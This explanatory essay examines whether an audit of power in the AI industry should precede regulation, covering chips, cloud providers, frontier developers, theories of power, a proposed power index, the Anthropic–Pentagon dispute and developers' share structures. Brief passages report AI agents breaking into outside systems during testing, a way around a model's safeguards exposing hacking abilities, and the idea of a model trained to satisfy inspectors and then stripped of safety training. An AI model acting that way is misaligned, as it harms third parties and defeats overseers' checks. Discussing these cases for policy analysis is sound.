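# Auditing power in the AI industry before regulating it: can rules reach the leading developers?

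## The argument and the background it needs

An audit of power in artificial intelligence (AI) is a systematic inquiry into who can decide how companies build and use AI, how they exercise that power, and over whom. Some critics of the industry want lawmakers to conduct one before they write rules for the companies that build the most capable systems. They suspect that rules for finished products arrive too late, because the most consequential decisions come earlier, when a company chooses what to train or signs a contract for computing power. Many people disagree, some because they think rules on harmful uses are enough, and others because they think lawmakers already know which companies to regulate and should start with them.

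### Who makes AI

AI production starts with chips, because building a model, the trained program at the core of an AI system, takes vast numbers of specialised processors. In 2026, Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, pointed to the handful of firms involved in making them: Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Samsung.

Cloud providers install the chips in data centres and rent out the computing power. In *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, Ramzanali (2025) describes warehouses of servers that draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity and use millions of gallons of cooling water a day, and reports that three providers control two-thirds of the business. In a talk, *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ramzanali names them as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. He argues that they give some customers preference when allocating computing power and sign exclusivity agreements that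 keep new competitors out.

The most important customers here are the frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest capability available. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says there are five to ten of them in the United States and that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The AI Now Institute, a research group that has studied the industry critically since 2017, listed the main ones in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*: Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

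Investors supply the money. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. Google is also a cloud provider and develops its own models, so it has invested in a rival. A developer's backers are the investors, cloud providers and chipmakers whose money or supplies it depends on.

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services, whether or not it built the system. Deployers that rely on another company's model can be badly exposed if they lose access to it. Windsurf, which sold an AI coding tool, relied on Anthropic's model Claude. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI* recounts that Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access after public reports that OpenAI was in talks to buy the company. Users, the people who type in the requests, are at the end of the chain, along with many people who never chose to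 deal with AI but had a bank or an immigration office use it on them. The AI Now Institute puts more weight on this last group, writing that AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us".

### Regulation, audits and legal reach

Regulation means binding rules that a public authority makes, checks and enforces. A promise between companies does not qualify, even if a president signs it. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a safety accord with President Donald Trump at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that this "morally binding" document leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

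An audit ordinarily checks a firm against a standard. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a wide range of industries use audits to monitor whether firms comply with regulation. An audit of power would have no rule to check against, because its supporters want it to happen before regulation. It would look more like a parliamentary inquiry or a competition authority's study of a market. The word "audit" remains in use, although it is slightly misleading for this reason.

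A regulator's legal reach is the set of people and acts the law gives it power over, including whose documents it can demand and whose conduct it can forbid. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and polices competition, already has some reach into frontier developers. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported an industry-wide inquiry into the dangers AI poses to consumers. Two weeks later, Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reported subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. So the FTC can obtain the developers' documents, though its basis for doing so in this inquiry is harm to consumers.

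Governments can also reach developers in ways few people expected. In June 2026 US officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two of its models, Fable and Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Amazon had told the officials about a way around Fable's safeguards that could expose its hacking abilities. The government then imposed export controls so strict that Anthropic took the models offline. No statute had been written for such a case, and researchers quoted at the time complained that the government was regulating by emergency.

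Every rule has a trigger, the condition that decides who or what it covers. For AI the trigger can be a feature of a use, a model or a company:

- A use: a law could put duties on anyone who screens job applicants with AI. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, is Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a use-based bill.
- A model: California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.
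- A company: a statute could cover every developer whose yearly spending on AI research passes a set sum, which is the approach Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer.

People who favour rules on uses want developers to stay free to experiment, and point out that many of the worst uses, such as identity fraud, are already illegal. People who favour rules on models answer that rules on uses create paperwork for everyone who adopts AI, when a few developers could do it instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan think both are poor targets, because the methods for building powerful systems change faster than a statute can.

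A product rule is a legal duty that starts when someone sells or releases an AI system or puts it to a particular use. Use-based rules are product rules. A rule on models is a product rule if its duties begin only at release, but not if they begin during training.

### The argument in five steps

With those terms in place, the case for auditing power first runs as follows:

1. A few developers and their backers hold most of the influence over AI.
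2. Rules on products do not reach the most consequential decisions of these companies.
3. The same companies shape the rules.
4. Lawmakers cannot aim rules well without knowing who controls what.
5. Therefore an audit of power should come before regulation.

No single published text appears to set out all five steps. The argument combines claims from several authors, some of whom would probably reject the conclusion, so it helps to see who holds which part and what evidence could change their minds.

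The claim that power over AI is concentrated has the most defenders. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, a small number of corporations and countries control most of the computing infrastructure, talent and data that frontier AI requires. In a short 2024 piece, *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, Myers West, the AI Now Institute's managing director, makes nearly the same claim and adds that these firms have steered AI research for over a decade. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy coalition, locates the power more narrowly, in a few individuals who dominate the companies. Large firms can also have influence without ownership. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* describes how they hand out cloud credits that steer start-ups and academics towards building on the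 large firms' models.

Most of this evidence measures resources rather than control, which is the ability to decide or veto what a company does through shares, votes, contracts or dependence. A backer may own a large stake in a developer and still have no say over when it releases a model. A record of backers using such a veto, or contracts that stop a developer from taking its business elsewhere, would therefore confirm the first premise. Evidence that developers switch suppliers easily, or that newcomers keep reaching the frontier, would weaken it. The June 2026 episode provides evidence both for and against the premise. Amazon, a backer, started it by speaking to officials, which suggests real influence. But it was the government that used force, and a developer that officials can push offline within days does not hold all the power over its own models.

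The claim that product rules miss the important decisions is partly about timing. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, argues that rules covering only deployment and use come too late, because a spy or a criminal could steal a model as soon as training begins. It also rejects rules that cover only development. A firm could train a model to behave safely and satisfy the inspectors, then undo the safety training, which tends to reduce performance, and release the harmful version.

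The AI Now Institute reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It criticizes a "misplaced focus" on whether one system or application is good or bad, and says the public should instead ask whether OpenAI's power, which is tied to Microsoft's, is good for society. Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf fits this criticism, because the problem was one company's freedom to withhold a product that had nothing wrong with it.

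Events in September 2026 gave this premise some support. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed new cases of AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps, breaking into outside systems during testing, including government websites. In the same month, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. A duty that starts at release would not have covered the break-ins or the decision to pause. But laws other than product rules may reach training. Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, and if it succeeds without a new statute, it will have applied existing law to training. The premise would also weaken if the FTC's consumer inquiry ended in orders about how companies test models before release. If the inquiry covers only what consumers see, it will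 give the critics a good example.

The claim that the companies shape the rules is a claim about regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the industry they govern rather than the public. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, accept that industry has a proper part in making policy but warn that its extensive influence in the United States can still produce capture. Critics can point to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told a Senate hearing in 2023 that regulation was "essential" and fifteen months later was lobbying against a minor safety provision, as the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* recounts. They can also point to the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building for themselves. The companies say they modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves,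 but Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a federal agency oversees the stockbrokers' body and no agency would oversee this one.

However, the companies do not all want the same rules. In February 2026, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) described two rival political funds, one with money from OpenAI's president and the other with a major donation from Anthropic. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared five developers' proposals and found that they varied and lacked clear rules. Then, at the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, as *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported. This would not be expected in a captured system, although a company can sincerely ask for limits and still prefer the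 version its own lawyers drafted.

The better test is the text of the laws that pass. The premise would gain support if those laws followed the companies' drafts where the drafts depart from the public interest. A binding law that developers fought and that works against their interests would count against it. Stalled bills are weak evidence either way. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, but that alone does not show that any company was behind the move.

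The sources cover the need to know who controls what less fully than they first appear to. The title of O'Reilly's *You Can’t Regulate What You Don’t Understand* states the general idea. In *There can be no AI regulation without corporate transparency*, a Stanford Cyber Policy Center column, Marietje Schaake wonders whether political leaders can make good policy when they know so little about AI and the companies are growing more secretive. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) makes an earlier case for continuous public measurement, partly so that governments can compare their AI industries with those of other countries. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) blames a lack of staff, noting that Congress lost its in-house technology experts in 1995 and never replaced them.

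All four are about ignorance of the technology or the industry in general. Ignorance of who holds control is a narrower complaint, and a legislature could learn about the technology and the industry without learning that. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, comes closest to making this narrower point. It proposes an index of how power is spread among AI's main actors, and argues that documenting disparities in power would help to supply a prerequisite for accountability, "the capacity to generate an account".

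Lawmakers do have some information about who holds power in the AI industry. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) presented a chart of the companies and lobbying firms trying to shape AI rules. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) scores AI producers on how far the people they affect can influence them. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) examines the corporate structures of leading AI companies and the levers that could hold them to their stated missions. These sources are partial, and the people who produced them cannot compel a company to answer. Confirming the fourth premise would require finding a rule that did not work as intended because its drafters were wrong about who made the decisions. If a simple trigger such as yearly spending caught the right companies without any research into who holds power, that would be strong evidence against the premise.

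The AI Now Institute came nearest to the conclusion in 2023, when its researchers wrote that meaningful checks on AI "must start with confronting the concentration of power" in the tech industry. But confronting power is not the same as auditing it, and the institute's later work treats the facts as plain enough to act on. The conclusion, which is the fifth step, puts the audit before regulation, but the first four steps do not show why an inquiry and a first set of rules could not proceed together. Ball and Ramakrishnan would nearly reverse the order, since they want regulation partly for the knowledge it would produce.

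Some evidence on this may come soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress on 3 January 2027 and gain the power to subpoena. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that members have promised, including those into AI companies, Nvidia and chips, and the White House's ties to industry. The case for auditing before regulating will be much stronger if those subpoenas turn up contracts or voting rights that lead members to redraft their bills, but the delay will be hard to defend if the bills come out much as they would have anyway.

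## What an audit of power would measure

Members of Congress who want to subpoena evidence of power in the AI industry will first have to decide what counts as evidence. Political scientists have argued about that since the 1950s, and the answer affects which documents an auditor should ask for.

### Three accounts of power

In 1957 the American political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 fits this definition well, because officials wanted two models offline and the company would otherwise have kept them running. Most cases are less clear. If a developer delays a release after a call from its largest investor, an auditor has to show that the release would have gone ahead without the call.

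Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that one party can also exercise power by keeping a question from coming up for decision. The White House safety accord of September 2026, which names no public authority to enforce it, might be an example. The companies may have told officials that they would not sign anything with a regulator in it, so that officials never drafted such a clause. The companies would then have exercised power without having to win an argument. But the White House may never have wanted a regulator, in which case they exercised none. The signed text would be the same either way, so an auditor would need the drafts and the correspondence.

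Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View*, went further and argued that A can shape what B wants, so that B accepts an arrangement as natural or inevitable and never objects. Suppose that years of company messaging had convinced voters that nobody can slow AI down. Voters who might have wanted limits would not ask for them, and an auditor would find neither a dispute nor a suppressed proposal. This kind of power may matter a great deal, but it is very hard to audit because the auditor has to know what people would have wanted without the messaging. The audit would also count anyone who sincerely thinks AI is unstoppable as a victim of that messaging. An audit that had to withstand cross-examination would probably exclude people's preferences and concentrate on decisions and agendas.

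### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, a 2025 proposal by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, is a detailed attempt to make these ideas measurable. It builds on Dahl's account of power and leaves his critics' views for a possible later extension. It covers only what theorists call episodic power, meaning power that somebody exercises, and not dispositional power, a capacity that exists whether or not anyone uses it.

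That restriction is awkward for an audit of AI companies, because control is a capacity and exists even when unused. A cloud provider that has never used its contractual veto has not exercised power, but the developer will still plan around the veto. The index could list the contract among the provider's resources, but an audit of control would have to report it as a separate finding.

The method starts by sorting the people and organisations involved into four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. It then takes them in pairs and treats each direction separately, since a university's power over a company differs from the company's power over the university. Each relation from A to B gets a vector, which is an ordered list of entries:

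(bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B)

- **Bases** are the resources A could draw on, such as money, data or legal authority. They do nothing by themselves.
- **Means** are the ways A uses those resources on B, for instance by passing a law or funding a laboratory.
- **Scope** is the set of B's actions that A can affect.
- **Degree** is how far A can change the probability of each action in the scope.
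- **Cost to A** is what it costs A to exert the influence.
- **Cost to B** is what B pays for its response. The paper's text describes this as the cost of complying, while its diagram shows the cost of refusing.

A simple way to write the degree for an action *s* is as a difference between two probabilities:

degree(*s*) = P(B does *s* if A intervenes) − P(B does *s* if A does not)

If a developer had a 20 per cent chance of publishing a safety report unprompted and a 90 per cent chance after a government demanded it, the government's degree of power over that action would be 0.7. The second probability is Dahl's counterfactual, which nobody can observe directly.

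Four groups produce only 12 directed relations, but one group, the "technology sector", contains Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. The audit would therefore leave out the relations between developers and their backers, which interest the industry's critics most. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that none of their groups is monolithic and suggest that a final version might split the technology sector into ten. That would make 13 actors, 156 directed relations and 936 entries, not counting the separate actions within each scope.

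Experts would use the Delphi method to agree on how to fill those entries. In this method, participants answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers after each one. The first round would test whether the experts think such an index is feasible. Later rounds would settle which actors to include, which indicators and data to use, and who should do the measuring, until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity would help keep the panel from reproducing the usual hierarchy, in which experts from technology companies and universities can intimidate people from civil society.

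The finished index would include a power profile of each actor, a set of scores for each pair of actors, and a written report on what the scores leave out. The paper proposes the concept but contains no measurements. It covers the first of the ten steps in a standard handbook on building indices, and no scores appear to have been published as of early December 2026.

### Anthropic and the US government

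One pair, Anthropic and the US defence and intelligence agencies, is documented well enough to try the method on. The agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the two sides ended up in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) has a long section of facts, most of which neither side disputes.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on how the military could use Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel it to supply Claude without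 the limits.

Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal supply chain risk designation came in early March and was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

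The court's facts are enough for a rough version of the vector in both directions:

| | Government over Anthropic | Anthropic over the government |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Procurement law, a large budget, the president's audience | Models with "exquisite capabilities", as Hegseth put it; expertise; public attention |
| Means | Threats, the designation, orders to agencies and contractors | Contract terms, refusal to sign, public statements, lawsuits |
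| Scope | Anthropic's terms of use and its sales | The Pentagon's uses of Claude and its access to newer models |
| Degree | Potentially large for sales; none for the last two limits | None over the workings of a model after delivery; unclear for future models |
| Cost to A | Replacing Claude within 180 days; litigation | Possibly billions of dollars in 2026 revenue |
| Cost to B | If it refuses, possibly billions in revenue; if it complies, limits it considers essential | If it refuses, a search for another supplier; if it complies, two uses of Claude |

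The dispute was mainly about the degree of power Anthropic had. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Judge Rita Lin's order describes a much weaker power. Anthropic's limits were only written terms, which it could not enforce technically, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. It also could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken the terms.

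The government's lawyers eventually stopped relying on the idea that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that the company might sabotage a later version. Anthropic does have a supplier's ordinary power to improve, delay or withhold later versions. The government evidently wanted those versions, because in April senior White House officials were discussing joint work on Mythos, Anthropic's new model, with the company's chief executive.

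The scope of the ban is also uncertain. Hegseth's post banned contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department described a far narrower measure in court. Contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon and, under a general licence, even to write software for a national security system. But an auditor who read only the legal position would miss much of what happened. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

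Two courts then reached opposite results under different statutes. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand, and misused a statute aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion under a 2018 procurement security law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk.

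The judges seem to have had different kinds of power in mind. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic could interfere with Claude and would do so, and found almost none. The appeals majority gave more weight to what might happen. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that one of the two judges in the majority had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That opacity is a reason for caution about AI in weapons generally, but a weaker reason for singling out Anthropic, since the government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

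Judges have disagreed even about how much the government's actions could harm Anthropic. The appeals court described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" when it declined to suspend the exclusion in April, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin wrote that the government's actions threatened to cripple the company. Their assessments differ partly because Lin was also considering the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, and partly because they judged the harm differently.

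The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No ruling appears to have followed by early December.

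Antitrust authorities can describe market concentration with a single number, the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. This works because the shares are all in the same unit. Power has no such unit, so a single score would depend on how the auditor weighted its parts. Suppose an auditor gave the government invented scores of 0 for its effect on Anthropic's last two limits and 0.9 for its effect on the company's military sales. With a weight of *w* on the first and 1 − *w* on the second, the total is 0.9(1 − *w*), which can be anything from 0 to 0.9. A reader who saw only the total couldn't tell whether the government had got what it wanted.

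Kim and colleagues call a single absolute measure of power futile, but they also admire indices that reduce a complicated subject to one figure, because politicians and journalists notice them. The Anthropic case suggests that an audit of power should not produce such a figure. Subtracting Anthropic's power over the government from the government's power over Anthropic would not help either. The government could do great damage to Anthropic's business and still fail to change two sentences in a contract, and an audit should report both facts.

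### How it differs from other audits

Several kinds of inquiry are already called audits or do similar work, and companies may offer one of them as a substitute for an audit of power. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) distinguishes technology audits, which test what a system does, from process audits, which examine how its provider manages quality and risk.

A bias audit compares how a system treats different groups of people. The method is partly based on experiments in which social scientists sent employers similar résumés under different names. In the best-known one, résumés with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more callbacks. New York City now requires bias audits for some automated hiring tools. Such an audit could detect discrimination by Claude, but it would not have covered Hegseth's ultimatum.

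A model evaluation tests a model's abilities and behaviour. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before the military uses it, by giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with those of people and other models. Those tests might show whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, one of the points in dispute, but not who is entitled to decide this when the supplier and the customer disagree.

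Checking a company's safety claims means comparing its conduct with its own statements. For example, an inspector could examine the access arrangements to test Anthropic's claim that it cannot reach a model on the Pentagon's systems. The result would be useful to an audit of power, but a company can keep every promise and still have more influence over its customers, or be more dependent on its investors, than the public would like.

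An audit of power therefore needs different evidence, because it examines the relation between organisations. The useful documents are contracts, records of voting rights, draft agreements and threatening letters. The audit might find that a particular investor could have stopped a release, or that a customer had no realistic way to leave.

### The power test

*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) comes closest to a ready-made questionnaire. It begins with an algorithm that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The algorithm predicted future costs as a stand-in for medical need, and Ragnedda and Ruiu write that it was "competently predicting the wrong thing". Hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk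 score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra support from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

An audit that accepts the institution's chosen target could pass a system like that. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask four more questions:

1. Who defined the problem?
2. Who controls the system?
3. Who receives the benefits and bears the errors?
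4. Who can contest the decision?

These questions were written for deployed systems that affect people's access to things like health care, welfare and jobs. Each question changes when an auditor asks it of a frontier developer, which is an organization rather than a single system.

On the first, they want to know who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, and what would happen without the AI system. A hospital can answer all of that. A developer trains a general model with no single objective, so auditors would have to ask who decides what to train, how capable to make it and which uses to forbid. Anthropic and the Pentagon each claimed the right to decide which uses to forbid. It is also less clear what would happen without a developer's model. A hospital that drops an algorithm can go back to its doctors' judgment, whereas a developer that withholds a model may lose the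 customer to a rival. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, according to a press report cited in Lin's order.

The question about control covers who owns the data, models, computing infrastructure and intellectual property, and whether an institution can change suppliers without losing essential services. For a hospital, this mostly means examining its vendors. An auditor of a developer has to examine its backers, which the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI partnerships has already partly done, and also its customers. The way a model is delivered can give a customer much of the control over it. Anthropic built Claude and wrote its terms of use, but the Pentagon decides what happens to the copy on its own systems.

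Benefits and errors are much harder to trace at a frontier developer than at an agency. Ragnedda and Ruiu give the example of a system that saves an agency money by shifting the work of appeals and paperwork onto applicants, whom an auditor can find in the agency's files. A frontier developer has no such list of the people it affects, and the owners of the websites that AI agents broke into during tests this year may never have dealt with the companies running the tests. An auditor could still ask who profits if a release goes well and who bears the losses if it goes badly, but would have to look for the answer in investment agreements and liability clauses, because there are no error rates by group to consult.

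The last question applies only when there is a decision to contest. A rejected applicant can ask for a human review, but nobody gets a letter when a company starts training a model. For the public to have any say at that stage, a regulator, legislature or court must act on its behalf. The question also applies to government decisions. Anthropic learned of its formal designation from a letter that took effect immediately and offered thirty days to appeal. Lin held that the company should have had a hearing first.

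The proposal's questions apply reasonably well to developers, but the procedures for asking them do not. The proposal is appealing partly because it needs no new agency. Regulators would add the questions to existing procedures, such as impact assessments and procurement reviews. Those procedures begin when somebody prepares to sell, buy or deploy a system, so a power test that covered decisions about training would need its own legal basis.

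### An audit without a standard

A more basic objection is that audits ordinarily need a standard, and nobody has agreed on one for how much power an AI company, an investor or a government may have over the others. Kim and colleagues deliberately avoid proposing one. They do not want equal power for everybody, since governments ought to have more say than companies over legislation.

The Pentagon dispute shows why it is so difficult to agree on a standard. Hegseth found it unacceptable for a supplier to have a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, takes a milder version of his side. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a vendor on which the military depends "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its product. Anthropic objected to a defence secretary having "virtually unchecked power" over contractors,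 a phrase from its rehearing petition that appears in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Both complaints were about excessive power, and an auditor who upheld either one would have been taking a position on how a democracy should control its army, which probably nobody would want an auditor to settle.

Supporters of an audit can reply that an inquiry does not have to pass or fail anyone, and the word's history supports them. Mökander traces it to the Latin *auditus*, "a hearing", which in Roman times referred to the official examination of spoken accounts. Lin's order is a good recent example. Before the lawsuit, the public had heard that Anthropic wanted a veto over the military and might switch off its models in the middle of a war. The litigation established that the company had no technical means of doing so. It also showed that the day after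 Hegseth signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Establishing these facts did not require a theory of acceptable power, and supporters of the Pentagon can use them as easily as supporters of Anthropic.

This reply seems right, with two reservations. First, choosing what to measure already involves a judgment. The hospital algorithm went wrong because it used cost, which was easy to measure, in place of need. An audit that measured computing power or market share because the figures were available would repeat the mistake. Second, readers tend to take an absence of criticism as approval. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort. A developer that came through an inquiry without an adverse finding would surely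 mention it in its next dispute with a regulator, even if the investigators had repeatedly said they were clearing nobody.

A modest standard might still be possible. Ragnedda and Ruiu's questions contain two tests that people could accept without agreeing on how power should be distributed: whether the weaker party can leave, and whether it can appeal to someone independent. The Pentagon could leave Anthropic and gave itself 180 days to do so, while Anthropic could appeal only after the damage had begun. An auditor could report on both points for every important contract in the industry and leave the question of how power should be distributed to politicians.

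### Independence and access

Auditors have to be independent of the people they examine. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note that outsiders rarely trust a company's internal audits, partly because companies seldom share the results. Ragnedda and Ruiu add that a provider should not be able to define the benchmark, select the evidence and decide what counts as success without outside scrutiny. They want regulators to approve auditors and require them to disclose their financial relationships.

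The AI Power Disparity Index is in tension with that advice. Its Delphi panel would include people from technology companies, who would help choose the indicators used to measure their own employers' power. Anonymous rounds stop a senior executive from dominating the discussion, but they do not remove the executive's interest in the outcome. But excluding the companies would deprive the panel of information about their contracts that no other member has. It would probably be safer to take evidence from the companies and let other people choose the indicators.

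A government auditor also has a conflict of interest when the government is one of the parties. An executive agency examining the relationship between Anthropic and the Pentagon, for example, would be reporting on its own branch of government. Universities are not fully independent either, since they depend on companies for money and computing power, and the index paper had some support from a research centre linked to NIST, the federal standards agency. That support does not make the paper's analysis wrong, but these conflicts suggest that no single institution should run the whole audit, and that a legislature or a court is better placed than a ministry to examine the government's part in it.

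Access to documents is likely to be a bigger obstacle than independence. Mökander points out that safety auditors in other industries rely on the cooperation of the firms they inspect and often struggle to get evidence, and he expects intellectual property and privacy law to make this worse in AI. Outside auditors of frontier companies already have to negotiate for what they see. An audit of power would need even more sensitive material, because the contracts that show who depends on whom also contain prices, exclusivity terms and the conditions under which a backer can withdraw.

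The public can read the emails and draft clauses in the Anthropic case because Anthropic sued, and even the company did not see the documents behind its designation until after it had filed. Developers and their cloud providers have strong reasons to settle disagreements quietly, so an auditor cannot count on litigation. Without a subpoena or a statutory duty to disclose, their contracts will mostly stay private.

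For public-sector purchases, Ragnedda and Ruiu would write access into the contract from the start, including change logs, incident reports and independent testing. Where a real security concern or trade secret prevents full publication, they would put the details in a confidential annex and publish a meaningful summary. This works well if a regulator can read the annex and act on it, but less well for an inquiry meant only to inform, because a company's lawyers will want to put details such as the clause that gives a backer its veto in the annex.

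## Who controls the leading developers

Contracts between developers and their backers usually stay private, but when Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, US securities law required it to disclose who owned the company, who could vote, and how much it had promised to spend with its suppliers (Anthropic 2026). An auditor has to check each of these separately. Amazon, for example, owns more of Anthropic than the seven founders do together but has no vote.

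An outsider can have power over a developer in four ways. Ownership is a right to part of the profits, and to part of the price if somebody buys the company. Voting control is the ability to elect directors and decide other shareholder questions. Contractual control comes from an agreement that, for example, lets a partner veto a decision or use the developer's technology. Dependence exists when the developer cannot easily replace a supplier, which gives the supplier influence even if no document grants it.

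### Who has the votes

Google DeepMind is the simplest case, because Google owns all of it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million, according to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks in which DeepMind sought a more independent legal structure. No outside shareholder or trustee had a say in that decision.

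Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control its parent company, Alphabet, because they hold most of a special class of shares with ten votes each. Common Wealth calculates that these shares gave them 51.5 per cent of the votes at the end of 2023, although the whole class was only about 7 per cent of Alphabet's shares. *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025) puts their voting power at 90 per cent, but that figure may come from confusing their share of the votes with their share of the special class, which was 86.5 per cent.

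At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has over 60 per cent of the votes by Renta's count, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. Elon Musk has similar power over xAI because he holds a majority of the votes at his rocket company SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. Renta adds that Texas, where Musk moved SpaceX, now lets companies block lawsuits from shareholders who don't own a large amount of stock. Someone with this much control can also withdraw a company's promises. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had, without announcing it, given up its legal status as a public benefit corporation, which commits a company to a social purpose as well as profit.

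Anthropic's structure is much more complicated. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before the listing, describes five classes of share:

- **Class A**, which the public can buy, has one vote per share.
- **Class F** is a single share that belongs to a company set up by the seven founders. It has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and no right to profits.
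- **Class T** belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. It elects and removes a majority of the directors, and has no right to profits either.
- **Class N** belongs mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google. It earns the same profits as Class A but generally has no vote.
- **Class E**, for employees other than the founders, votes only on a few matters.

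Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that their votes will usually not affect the result. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains two exceptions. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow the public's. The special share also disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, the founders can sell or give away nearly all their ordinary shares and still decide most votes. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent.

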